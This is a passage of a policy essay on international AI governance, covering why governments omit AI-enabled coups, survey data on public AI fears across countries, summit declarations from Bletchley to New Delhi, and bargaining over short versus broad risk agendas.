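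The American pursuit of dominance helps explain why the two countries have no joint position on concentration, but not why texts that the United States did not sign also omit coups. The United States and Britain both refused to sign the Paris statement. Britain cited a lack of clarity about global governance and too little attention to national security, so the passage on market concentration was probably not its main objection.

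Governments may also leave out AI-enabled coups because such coups are speculative and hard to measure. Nobody has carried out the kind of coup that Davidson and colleagues describe, whereas anyone with the data can calculate a market share. But loss of control was also speculative when governments at Bletchley expressed concern about it in 2023, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

The difficulty of measurement probably matters more. Developers can test whether a model copies itself, but no accepted test measures how easily a president could use AI to ignore a court. A speaker in a United Nations transcript argued that "concentration of infrastructure becomes concentration of evidence", because those with the most computing power have more influence over which risks get measured. The panel lists biological attacks and jobs among its examples of important gaps in the evidence, but does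 not mention the seizure of a state there or in its example topics for planned briefs.

Self-interest seems to best explain why governments are silent about incumbents, and the pursuit of dominance seems to best explain why countries don't agree. Both conclusions are inferred from which dangers governments name and which they leave out. There is no public record of a government asking negotiators to remove a reference to AI-enabled coups, and most governments may never have considered the subject.

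### When restricting AI concentrates power

Keeping a dangerous model away from terrorists means giving some people access and refusing others. When AI developers gave only selected organisations access to their best models for finding software flaws, these private companies decided who would be protected first. The United Nations panel remarked on the developers' "decisive role".

The panel sets out the trade-off by type of model:

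| Type of model | Control for outsiders | Developer's ability to prevent misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | None | The most possible, but still insufficient |
| Open-weight | Medium | Almost none |
| Open-source, with some of the means to reproduce it | Medium to high | Almost none |

A safety official would want few organisations to hold a dangerous model, because each additional holder makes a leak more likely. If each has a 1 percent chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is about 3 percent with three holders and about 63 percent with a hundred. For someone worried about coups, a single holder is the worst case, because nobody else would have the means to resist. A second and third holder could help a great deal if they were independent, but three companies that all answered to the same president might be little better than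 one.

Sharing with several groups, as Davidson and colleagues propose, is therefore more sensible than either secrecy or publishing every model. But somebody has to choose the groups. The Chinese government would see a list made by the US government as an American alliance, and a company that made the list would gain influence over governments.

Nuclear weapons are a partial precedent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises only five countries as nuclear-weapon states. The other members accepted this in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the five would pursue disarmament. India refused to join and called the arrangement discriminatory. A similar bargain over AI would be harder to accept, because a country without the best models might miss out on medical research and economic growth as well as weapons. The panel suggests that wider access to computing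 power and support for regional AI development would make countries less dependent, and so less vulnerable to a supplier's threat to withdraw.

Governments could reduce the conflict by restricting particular abilities instead of whole models. A company can limit help with pathogens to a few approved laboratories and offer everyone else the same model without it. Legislators, courts and independent auditors could have access to the systems the executive uses and to records of the executive's instructions to those systems. They could then look for abuses of power without spreading knowledge useful to terrorists.

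## What people in different countries fear most

Public opinion on AI often conflicts with government policy. Americans are among the people most worried about AI, but their president does not want to regulate it strictly. Chinese respondents are among the most optimistic, although their government calls for global rules. It is harder to tell whether people fear the risks that states agree on, because pollsters seldom ask about biological weapons or AI that escapes control.

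### Surveys that ask about specific risks

Many international polls measure only general feelings about AI. In spring 2025, for example, Pew Research Center's *Concern and excitement about AI* found that a median of 34 percent of adults in 25 countries were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, which does not reveal what concerned them. Four other surveys are more specific:

- Ipsos (2026) polled 23,532 adults under 75 in 32 countries, including the United States and China, in March and April 2026. It asked whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence" would make several things better, worse or neither in the next three to five years. On average, 40 percent expected a worse job market and 45 percent expected online disinformation to get worse.
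- University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) reports answers from 47 countries to the question "How concerned are you about these potential negative outcomes of AI". Of 13 outcomes, cybersecurity risks worried the most people (85 percent were at least moderately concerned) and bias the fewest (68 percent). Misinformation worried 82 percent and job loss 80 percent. More than 48,000 people took part between November 2024 and January 2025, according to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025).
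- Munich Security Conference's *Munich Security Index 2026* (2026) covers 11,099 people in 11 countries, again including the United States and China, who answered in November 2025. They rated 32 risks to their own country, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, whether or not AI was involved.
- Public First, a London consultancy, polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries in 2026, but not in China, according to Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China’s AI models lead the global race but lack in trust*. Job loss, loss of human control over advanced AI and misuse by bad actors were among the most common fears, as GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports.

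The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* describes discussions with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. That averages fewer than 100 people per country, too few to rank each country's fears.

### How fears compare between countries

The first three columns of figures come from Ipsos and the last column from the Munich Security Conference.

| Country | AI will make the job market worse | AI will make online disinformation worse | Do not trust companies that use AI to protect their data | Cyberattacks are the top national risk |
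|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 25% | 24% | 20% | No |
| India | 26% | 20% | 21% | No |
| Brazil | 29% | 37% | 46% | No |
| Japan | 31% | 44% | 54% | Yes |
| South Africa | 41% | 36% | 32% | No |
| Germany | 48% | 53% | 47% | Yes |
| South Korea | 55% | 43% | 55% | Not polled |
| United States | 55% | 54% | 56% | No |
| Britain | 56% | 59% | 53% | Yes |
| France | 56% | 60% | 65% | No |
| Canada | 57% | 64% | 61% | No |

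Only the columns on jobs and disinformation come from the same survey question, so only those two can be ranked against each other. South Koreans are clearly more pessimistic about jobs than about disinformation, and the reverse is true in Japan. The two are nearly tied in China and the United States. The column on personal data is the closest these polls come to measuring views on surveillance, but it concerns companies, and people who trust companies with their data may still dislike police surveillance.

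The table has no column for AI weapons or loss of control because none of the four surveys provides comparable figures by country. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of nine countries, asked whether AI could threaten humanity's existence. But it combined the answers with those on unemployment, voter manipulation and "losing control over our lives" into one risk score, so the score doesn't show how the four fears rank.

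Fears about jobs depend heavily on whether pollsters ask people about their own job or about jobs in general. In the Ipsos survey, 52 percent of Chinese respondents thought AI was likely to replace their own job within five years, up from 43 percent in 2025, yet 55 percent expected AI to improve the job market. Among Americans, 25 percent expected AI to replace their own job. They were much more pessimistic about jobs overall. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 71 percent of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next two decades.

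According to the University of Melbourne and KPMG, countries differ more in their hopes than in their fears. Concern about the 13 outcomes they studied averaged 79 percent in advanced economies and 78 percent in emerging ones. It was lowest in China, at 67 percent. In most countries, people worried most about cybersecurity or losing contact with other humans. Job loss was the top or joint top concern in China, Egypt, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa.

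### Why China and much of Asia are more optimistic

In the Ipsos survey, 85 percent of Chinese and 80 percent of Indian respondents said AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 38 percent in the United States and Britain and 34 percent in Canada. *Trust in AI far higher in China than West, poll shows* (2025) reports a similar gap in a poll by the public relations company Edelman, in which 87 percent of respondents in China and 32 percent in the United States said they trusted AI.

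Indians are among the most excited about AI (79 percent) and also among the most nervous about it (63 percent). GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* (2026) reports that 40 percent of Generation Z adults in both India and the United States called the dangers of AI "very serious", compared with only 13 percent in China.

One explanation is economic growth, since people whose lives improved as their country industrialised may expect the next technology to help them too. Ipsos found that 77 percent of Chinese respondents thought AI would improve their country's economy, compared with 24 percent of Americans. It also found that excitement and economic hope tend to go together across the more excited countries. However, people who like AI for other reasons will probably also expect it to help the economy. South Korea fits the explanation badly, because it is rich and has grown slowly in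 recent years, yet 74 percent of its respondents were excited.

Trust in government might also matter, since people who expect officials to prevent the worst abuses have less to fear. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), trust in governments to regulate AI averages 54 percent and reaches 81 percent in Singapore. Ipsos describes the United States as unusual for combining low trust with high nervousness. But 58 percent of Singaporeans were nervous, compared with an average of 50 percent, so trust cannot be enough to calm people.

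Chinese respondents also use AI more. In the study by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, 89 percent of them used it at least every few months, compared with 53 percent of Americans. People who used AI more tended to expect more from it. But as AI tools spread between 2022 and 2024, the share of people worried about AI rose from 49 to 62 percent in the 17 countries that the researchers surveyed in both years.

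The last explanation is that Chinese respondents are careful about what they tell pollsters. The Munich Security Conference advises caution about its Chinese results for this reason. Chinese respondents gave low scores to every risk, including those unrelated to AI. Their highest score was 38 out of 100, for the risk posed by the United States, whereas Germans gave cyberattacks 75. The low scores could reflect real confidence in the state, or reluctance to tell a stranger that the state is unprepared. Censorship may also affect what people sincerely believe, since Chinese censors have removed widely shared posts about crashes involving self-driving cars.

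Caution can't be the whole explanation, because Indians, Thais and Indonesians are also optimistic. Chinese respondents are also fairly open about worrying over their jobs. *Technological trade-offs* reports that a Chinese state think-tank found the share of workers who worried that AI might replace them rose from 49 percent in 2024 to 59 percent in 2025. In Asterisk's *China's Last Bus*, Zilan Qian suggests that optimism and fear can look the same from outside in a population that lived through the mass layoffs of the 1990s. Someone afraid of being left behind may learn to use AI as eagerly as someone who loves it. This would explain why so many Chinese respondents are excited about AI and also expect it to take their jobs.

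Of these explanations, economic hope seems the strongest for Asia as a whole, and caution probably widens the gap in China's case. The surveys cannot show how much each contributes.

### Who answers, and what the questions leave out

Online panels miss people who are rarely online. In the study by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, 51 percent of respondents had a university degree. In India and Nigeria, 92 percent of respondents used AI regularly, but a smaller share of each country's population used the internet at all. Ipsos also recruits mainly online, so educated city dwellers are overrepresented in its samples from countries such as China and Brazil.

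The Ipsos survey may exaggerate how optimistic people in poorer countries are. In 2021 Gallup interviewed 125,000 people in 121 countries for a poll that aimed to represent whole populations. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *The world is split on its trust in artificial intelligence* reports that 39 percent thought AI would mostly help people in their country over the next 20 years and 28 percent thought it would mostly harm them. People in technology hubs were optimistic, while those in low-income regions were distrustful. The poll is older than ChatGPT, so opinion may have changed since, but newer data from Brazil show a similar discrepancy. Roughly half of Brazilians were more concerned than excited in the Pew Research Center survey, which used telephone and face-to-face interviews as well as online ones. In the Ipsos survey, 52 percent were excited and only 41 percent nervous.

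Part of that difference must come from the wording of the questions. The effect is clearer in Japan, where only 31 percent of respondents told Ipsos that AI products made them nervous, one of the lowest figures anywhere, while 70 percent told the University of Melbourne and KPMG that they felt worried about AI. The surveys were more than a year apart, but opinion is unlikely to have changed that much. The Japanese words for "nervous" and "worried" may not differ in the same way as the English ones. The second survey also counted anyone who was at least moderately worried, and asked some people about a particular use of AI, such as hiring or health care.

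"Loss of control" is a particularly unreliable phrase for making comparisons. EY (2026) found more concern about it in Australia and New Zealand than elsewhere, but connected this with people's willingness to let AI make decisions for them. Governments use the phrase for systems that nobody can shut down. A person could be terrified of such systems but comfortable letting AI make decisions for them, or the reverse.

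The 13 outcomes in the University of Melbourne and KPMG study do not include weapons, state surveillance or AI that escapes control. But many people in the Public First poll described scenarios in which AI "takes control", according to GZERO Media.

Some survey results are missing for China. Ipsos asked people in 31 countries whether they were comfortable with AI making realistic political advertisements, but published no figure for China, though the rest of the survey included it. The Munich Security Conference asked Chinese respondents about the breakdown of democracy in their country, but it is hard to know whether people in a one-party state would answer that question honestly.

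### Likely, severe or in need of regulation

Someone can think nuclear war is very unlikely, fear it more than anything else and still not want a new law about it. Most polls measure only one of these judgements. Ipsos measures what people expect to happen, while the University of Melbourne and KPMG measure concern, which probably depends on both how likely and how severe people think a harm would be.

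The Munich Security Conference asks people separately how soon a risk is likely to become serious, how bad the damage would be and how prepared their country is, along with two questions about the overall risk and its direction. Its index combines the five answers with equal weight. In a made-up example, a nuclear attack rated 9 out of 10 for severity, 2 for imminence and 4 on each of the other three questions would total 23 out of 50, or 46 on the index. A disinformation campaign rated 5 for severity, 8 for imminence and 6 on each of the others would score 62. The index can therefore rank a milder danger above a catastrophe because people expect it sooner. Seventy percent of Germans and 68 percent of Britons thought disinformation campaigns would be a major risk within five years.

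People can strongly support regulating AI without ranking it high among their fears. In a 2024 survey of students at two elite Chinese universities, AI came last among possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. The students still strongly supported regulating it, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Survey*. The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge* reports the Melbourne research's finding that 70 percent of people worldwide think AI needs regulation. This shows support for rules in general, but not that people would accept foreign inspectors. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sensibly uses separate questions for regulation and for international cooperation that reduces national sovereignty.

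### What experts and executives fear

Experts disagree about which AI risks are most concerning. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose the three risks, out of 24, that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks, counted as one risk, came first with 26.8 percent, followed by power centralisation with 23.5 percent and disinformation with 22.1 percent. If all 272 answered, only about nine people separated first place from second. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5 percent, about half the leading risk's share. Power centralisation ranked second even though governments rarely name it. Experts may know more about how AI could cause harm, but they have no special authority on which harms are worst.

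The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* includes a survey of business executives about risks to their countries. The survey can show what companies are preparing for, but it can't replace a public poll.

### Do people fear the risks that states agree on?

States agree most about loss of control and biological weapons, but these surveys provide no good evidence that people fear those two risks more than the ones states dispute. The Public First poll comes closest, because loss of human control was among the most common fears. However, job loss was also among them, and it is not one of the seven risks that governments discuss as possible catastrophes.

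In the G7, a group of large rich democracies, people ranked cyberattacks first among the 32 risks in the Munich Security Conference survey and disinformation from enemies third. Disinformation had risen nine places since 2021, while biological weapons had fallen seven. AI and autonomous robots rose 12 places. Chinese respondents ranked risks more as governments do. Biological and nuclear weapons were among their top risks in the *Munich Security Index 2025*, and a future pandemic came third a year later. But these answers cover weapons and pandemics of any origin, so they are weak evidence about fears of AI.

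People also don't divide along the same lines as their governments. The US government and the EU openly disagree about disinformation, yet Americans and Germans are almost equally likely to think AI will make it worse. In the Stanford HAI figures, 41 percent of Americans thought federal rules on AI would not go far enough, and 27 percent thought they would go too far. Trump's opposition to strict rules therefore has real support at home, but less than the opposite view.

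## Whether agreement shrinks when catastrophe is defined broadly

At the AI summits, the declarations with the broadest subjects attracted the most signatures. This suggests that governments do not agree less when they count more dangers as catastrophes, even though each addition could give some government a reason to refuse. But those declarations committed their signatories to very little, and most of what they added was help for poorer countries rather than limits on surveillance or censorship.

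### Four summit declarations

In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration at Bletchley Park. The signatories included the United States and China (James and Suleiman, *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI*, 2023). The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced two main texts. Only ten countries and the EU backed the leaders' declaration (Australian Government, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU endorsed a more specific text, the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (AI Seoul Summit, 2024).

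| Text | Main risks it names | What signatories promised | Who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Misuse and loss of control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology; disinformation; effects on human rights, fairness and privacy | To support research on frontier AI safety and meet again | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China |
| Seoul ministers' statement, May 2024 | Help with biological and chemical weapons; AI that evades human oversight or copies itself without approval | To propose thresholds for severe risks before the next summit | 27 countries and the EU, but not China |
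| Paris, February 2025 | Digital divides, market concentration, energy use, and effects on jobs and information | To keep discussing these subjects and to study AI's effects on work | About 60 countries, including China, but not the United States or Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Unequal access, energy use, and insecure or untrustworthy AI in general terms | Voluntary projects, such as sharing tools and examples | More than 80 countries, including the United States, China and Britain |

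About three times as many countries signed in New Delhi as at Bletchley Park, partly because Britain had invited only a small group.

China also accepted the Bletchley Declaration's passages on rights and privacy, although the summit is often remembered as narrow in scope. The passages said that governments needed to address these subjects, but did not describe any government as a threat to either.

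The Seoul ministers were much more specific. The UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* announced that countries would work together on thresholds, including for AI that helps build biological and chemical weapons. A threshold here is the point at which a model becomes too dangerous to release without extra safeguards. Of the 28 Bletchley countries, 25 signed again. Brazil, China and Ireland did not, although the EU's signature partly covers Ireland, and Mexico and New Zealand joined. The more specific text therefore lost very few signatures, but one of them was China's. Even the countries that signed did not follow through on this commitment together, because the Paris statement contained no thresholds.

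### Why China, the United States and Britain refused

China's own AI safety framework described the dangers four months after China refused in Seoul, so denial of them was not the reason it refused. China may have objected to setting thresholds jointly with other countries, which would have been a real commitment. Or it may have objected to the other participants, since the leaders' session had included only the United States and governments friendly to the United States.

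The countries involved seem to explain China's refusal better than the content of the Seoul statement does. China declined another text in Seoul in September 2024, on military AI, but in March it had co-sponsored a US-led General Assembly resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, as Siddiqui and colleagues note. That July the United States backed a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity. Still, both resolutions were much vaguer than the Seoul statement, so specificity may have mattered too.

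The United States and Britain refused to sign in Paris for almost opposite reasons. Britain wanted the text to say more about national security. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that "the AI future will not be won by hand-wringing about safety". The text said little about catastrophic risks, but it did mention sustainability and gender equality, which the three-week-old Trump administration was removing from American policy.

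A year later the same administration signed an equally broad text in New Delhi. Michael Kratsios, who led the US delegation, said there that "we totally reject global governance of AI", according to New India Abroad's *U.S. rejects global AI governance, pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit* (2026). He evidently thought the declaration was too weak to count as governance. He was also there to persuade other countries to build their AI on American technology, which gave him a reason to please the host.

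The breadth of a text therefore explains little about which governments refused to sign it. The politics of the host and of each government deciding whether to sign explain more, and specificity helps explain why texts with many signatures commit states to so little. Four summits are too few to separate these causes, especially because the American and British governments both changed between the second and the third.

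Events in summer 2026 also point to politics, as the United States and China each gathered governments around their own texts. In June, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement on the opportunities of AI at a meeting in Washington. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up China's World AI Cooperation Organization, Brookings reports. The United States does not reject all cooperation on risks, however. A State Department official said in June that it saw value in coordinating on "real-world harms", according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026).

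### What American and Chinese documents had in common

Siddiqui and colleagues compared what China and the United States were telling their own officials, companies and public. They left out international declarations because governments choose their words at summits partly to please one another. They collected 44 documents in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American, and sorted 430 passages by the risk or policy they discussed. They called an overlap strong if most of the passages showed the same understanding in both countries, and weak if most showed different understandings.

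| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Unreliable systems; too little information for users | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Dangerous capabilities, weak cybersecurity, bias, failure in unusual conditions, and systems nobody can explain | Testing, outside audits, licensing or registration, and labels on AI content |
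| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments, disclosure, legal liability, trial schemes, and limits on data or computing power |

The strongest agreement was on ordinary product quality. Both governments want chatbots to work and users to understand what they are using. Agreement therefore isn't simply greatest on mass death and weaker on less severe harms.

The weak overlap on privacy fits this account better, since privacy is the category closest to surveillance. But Siddiqui and colleagues discussed only the stronger overlaps in detail, so they do not explain what divided the two countries on privacy. They also had no category for military AI, state surveillance or power concentration, so their study cannot show how far the two countries differed on them.

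The category "dangerous capabilities" covered several very different risks. Chinese and American documents overlapped quite strongly on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Chinese documents contained little about AI persuasion, although Chinese regulators had long worried about algorithms that could mobilise the public. Self-replication and the evasion of human control appeared in some Chinese documents but were much more common in American ones. Much of the official common ground on loss of control is therefore recent.

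The overlap on cybersecurity included preventing the theft of model weights. This agreement may be less useful than it looks, because American officials worry that China will steal them. Siddiqui and colleagues sensibly suggest that the two governments focus on criminals and other private groups who might steal a model.

The ratings are approximate, and another team might have placed some subjects a level higher or lower. Two of the researchers judged each overlap separately and settled their disagreements by discussion, but they did not calculate how often they had initially agreed. The sample of documents was also unbalanced. Thirteen of the Chinese documents came from companies, compared with three of the American ones, and Biden's executive order on AI supplied a large share of the American passages.

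Trump has since revoked that order, and China's frameworks have moved closer to the revoked order's language on weapons and loss of control. His June 2026 order set up a classified process for identifying the most powerful models and asked developers for up to 30 days' access before release. Brookings points out that the new order does not specify what officials should test for. A new comparison would probably find more Chinese concern about severe risks and less American concern about bias. The amount of overlap might well be about the same, but on different subjects.

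### What governments asked for in Geneva

The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, on 6 and 7 July 2026, was a chance to see what a much larger group would choose to discuss. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that more than 3,000 people attended, including over 60 ministers. Each minister had three minutes to speak before the organisers switched off the microphone.

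The co-chairs' summary lists four areas of convergence, ranging from development to cooperation, and none of them is a catastrophic risk. The most specific danger in the UN Innovation Network's account of the summary is harm to children. The summary is weaker evidence than a declaration would be, because the co-chairs were describing what they had heard and no government had to sign it. The Dialogue's mandate also excluded military AI, though the prime minister of Luxembourg called for binding rules on it if voluntary principles fell short.

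The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions before the meeting. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, according to Brookings. Most other groups put safety first.

| Speaker | What it asked for | Dangers it mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Voluntary cooperation with companies and wider use of American AI | Harm to children, censorship, misuse |
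| China | An equal right to develop AI, open-source models, global standards | "Unforeseen" risks, without examples |
| European Union | Rules that match the level of risk, respect for human rights, independent science | Harm to children, attacks on power grids, a race to the bottom |
| Group of 77 and China, a large group of developing countries | Skills, computing power, finance and technology | Developing countries falling further behind |

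The American representative, Katie Strickland, called voluntary cooperation with industry the only approach to AI security agile enough to keep up, according to the United Nations' transcript of the second day, *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. The EU described its binding rules as a basis for trust and said that nobody would adopt AI without trust, in its *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). Both wanted people to trust AI, but they disagreed about whether binding rules would help.

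China's minister said that every country had an equal right to develop AI, whatever its "social system". China's ambassador in Geneva said that countries should be free to choose AI products "without being coerced into taking sides", according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China’s Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026). This position would appeal to a government that wants to buy from both powers.

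Development can also bring political disputes into the agenda. Zambia spoke for a group of countries that promotes AI capacity-building, and China promised to make full use of that group. The group's statement urged states not to impose unilateral economic measures that break international law, a description China could apply to American chip controls. It also said that AI suppliers should obey the laws of the countries where people use their products, which would include censorship laws.

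Many developing countries had simpler concerns. Indonesia's minister summed up her country's position as "capacity before compliance". Malawi's minister said his country lacked reliable energy, affordable data and enough trained people, yet others expected it to meet the same high standards as rich countries. He said it had to accept unacceptable risks or fall behind. For Malawi, missing out on AI is itself a serious danger, though few people would call it a catastrophe in the sense the Bletchley governments meant.

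Some governments named the risks that others avoid. Switzerland, speaking for a coalition of governments that support freedom online, warned of arbitrary surveillance. Georgia's president, Mikheil Kavelashvili, said the concentration of power in AI must not become an instrument of "totalitarian control", according to a United Nations transcript of the first day. The United Arab Emirates' AI minister recommended the separation of powers to protect against tyranny by technology. But Georgia's opposition accuses its government of authoritarian rule, and the Emirates does not allow political parties. Kavelashvili spoke of a threat to national sovereignty, which suggests he had foreign companies or governments in mind.

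### When adding an issue helps

A longer agenda can make agreement harder or easier, depending on which issues are added. James Sebenius, who had worked on the American delegation to the Law of the Sea negotiations, explained why in his 1983 article *Negotiation Arithmetic*. Adding an issue can destroy a possible deal if one side loses too much from it, but it can also create a deal if each side trades something it values less for something it values more.

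Suppose two governments, A and B, each get 0 without an agreement. A rule on keeping AI under human control is worth 2 to each. A ban on mass surveillance is worth 3 to A and −4 to B. Giving B access to A's technology is worth −1 to A and 3 to B. These numbers are only illustrative.

| What the agreement contains | A gets | B gets | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control rule | 2 | 2 | Both accept |
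| Control rule and surveillance ban | 5 | −2 | B refuses |
| Control rule, surveillance ban and technology access | 4 | 1 | Both accept |
| Control rule and technology access | 1 | 5 | Both accept |

Adding only the surveillance ban to the control rule prevents agreement, but adding technology access as well makes agreement possible again. B still does worse with all three issues than with the control rule alone, so it will hold out for the control rule alone if it can. A's first choice is an agreement on all three issues, and B's is one on the control rule and technology access. Both rank the control rule alone second, which makes it a natural compromise.

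B would prefer the full package to the control rule alone only if access were worth more than 4 to it. A would prefer the package too only if A lost less than 3 by providing access. The United States and China may be far from meeting the second condition. Advanced chips, the technology China most wants, could also strengthen its army, and American officials kept chip controls out of the September 2026 talks on an incident channel.

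The condition is easier to meet with poorer countries. The United States gives up much less by letting a Kenyan hospital use a powerful model than by selling chips to a rival. In return, Kenya might agree to stop people from running dangerous models in its data centres. This exchange resembles the payments used to persuade a reluctant state in game (c), except that each side offers something it can easily provide.

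An agreement that satisfies both governments can still be a bad one, because the numbers in the table measure only what governments gain and leave out the people B watches. A ban that leaves B's government worse off by 4, for example, might benefit B's citizens by far more.

The Law of the Sea treaty shows how fragile a package deal can be. Naval powers wanted free passage through straits for their ships and submarines, and many developing countries wanted a share of the minerals on the deep seabed. The 1982 treaty included both. By then Ronald Reagan had become president, and he rejected it because of the seabed rules. Changes in 1994 met many of the American objections and helped bring in other rich countries, but the US Senate has still not approved the treaty. A new government can undo a deal by valuing one part of it differently, and American policy on AI changed at least as sharply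 when Trump returned to office.

### The case for a short list

If a severe AI disaster is possible within a few years, rival states cannot put off working to prevent it until they agree about how to govern people. The United States and China have argued about human rights for decades, and a dangerous model could escape while they were still negotiating a definition of mass surveillance.

The nuclear test ban of 1963 is a good precedent. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had tried to ban all tests but could not agree on inspections for underground ones. The United States wanted at least seven inspections a year, and the Soviet Union would accept only two or three. So they banned only tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which other countries could detect from a distance. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but it did not end the arms race, and the superpowers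 went on testing underground for decades.

A short list also gives fewer governments a reason to block an agreement. In a forum that works by consensus, a state that objected to a single sentence on surveillance could hold up a rule on testing models for dangerous biological abilities. Governments that are concerned about surveillance can seek rules on it elsewhere, as European countries did with the Council of Europe's convention on AI.

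### The case for a longer one

A short list reflects the priorities of whoever chooses what goes on it. If only the governments with frontier developers choose, they will include dangers that threaten them and leave out those that they cause or could survive. Kenya's minister told the Geneva meeting that countries in the Global South could bear risks and harms they did not create. A country that depends on foreign AI might reasonably fear being cut off by its supplier more than it fears an escaped model.

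This objection is practical as well as moral. Models and computing power are spreading, so countries that had no say in a rule may later have to enforce it. They have less reason to do so if the rule protects other countries and slows their own development. The trade in technology access could give them a reason to enforce it.

Supporters of a longer list also have a precedent, the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, which 35 states signed. The Soviet Union wanted the West to accept Europe's post-war borders, Western governments wanted commitments on human rights, and the Act included both. Soviet leaders probably expected to ignore the passages on rights, and they jailed many of the dissidents who quoted them. But campaigners across Eastern Europe could now point to commitments their own governments had signed, and many historians think the Act helped weaken those governments. The Act took years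 to negotiate and had no means of enforcement.

Leaving out surveillance and power concentration creates a further danger. Some of the tools that might keep AI under control, such as monitoring who uses large amounts of computing power, would also give governments more information about their people. Two governments could use a safety agreement to justify collecting this information, and neither would have any reason to complain about the other.

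The short list is still the better starting point for the United States and China. Both benefit from warning each other about escaped models, and they can do so without changing how they govern. A short list is likely to fail for rules that almost every country must follow. Technology access is the most useful addition there because poorer countries have asked for it. A surveillance ban is much harder to obtain through bargaining. Governments that want one would do better to start with countries willing to accept it, and to insist that any safety agreement limit what officials may do with the information they collect.

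Governments can also leave a subject out of an agreement while acknowledging that it is unresolved. The 1963 test ban treaty allowed underground nuclear tests, but its preamble stated the aim of ending all nuclear tests.
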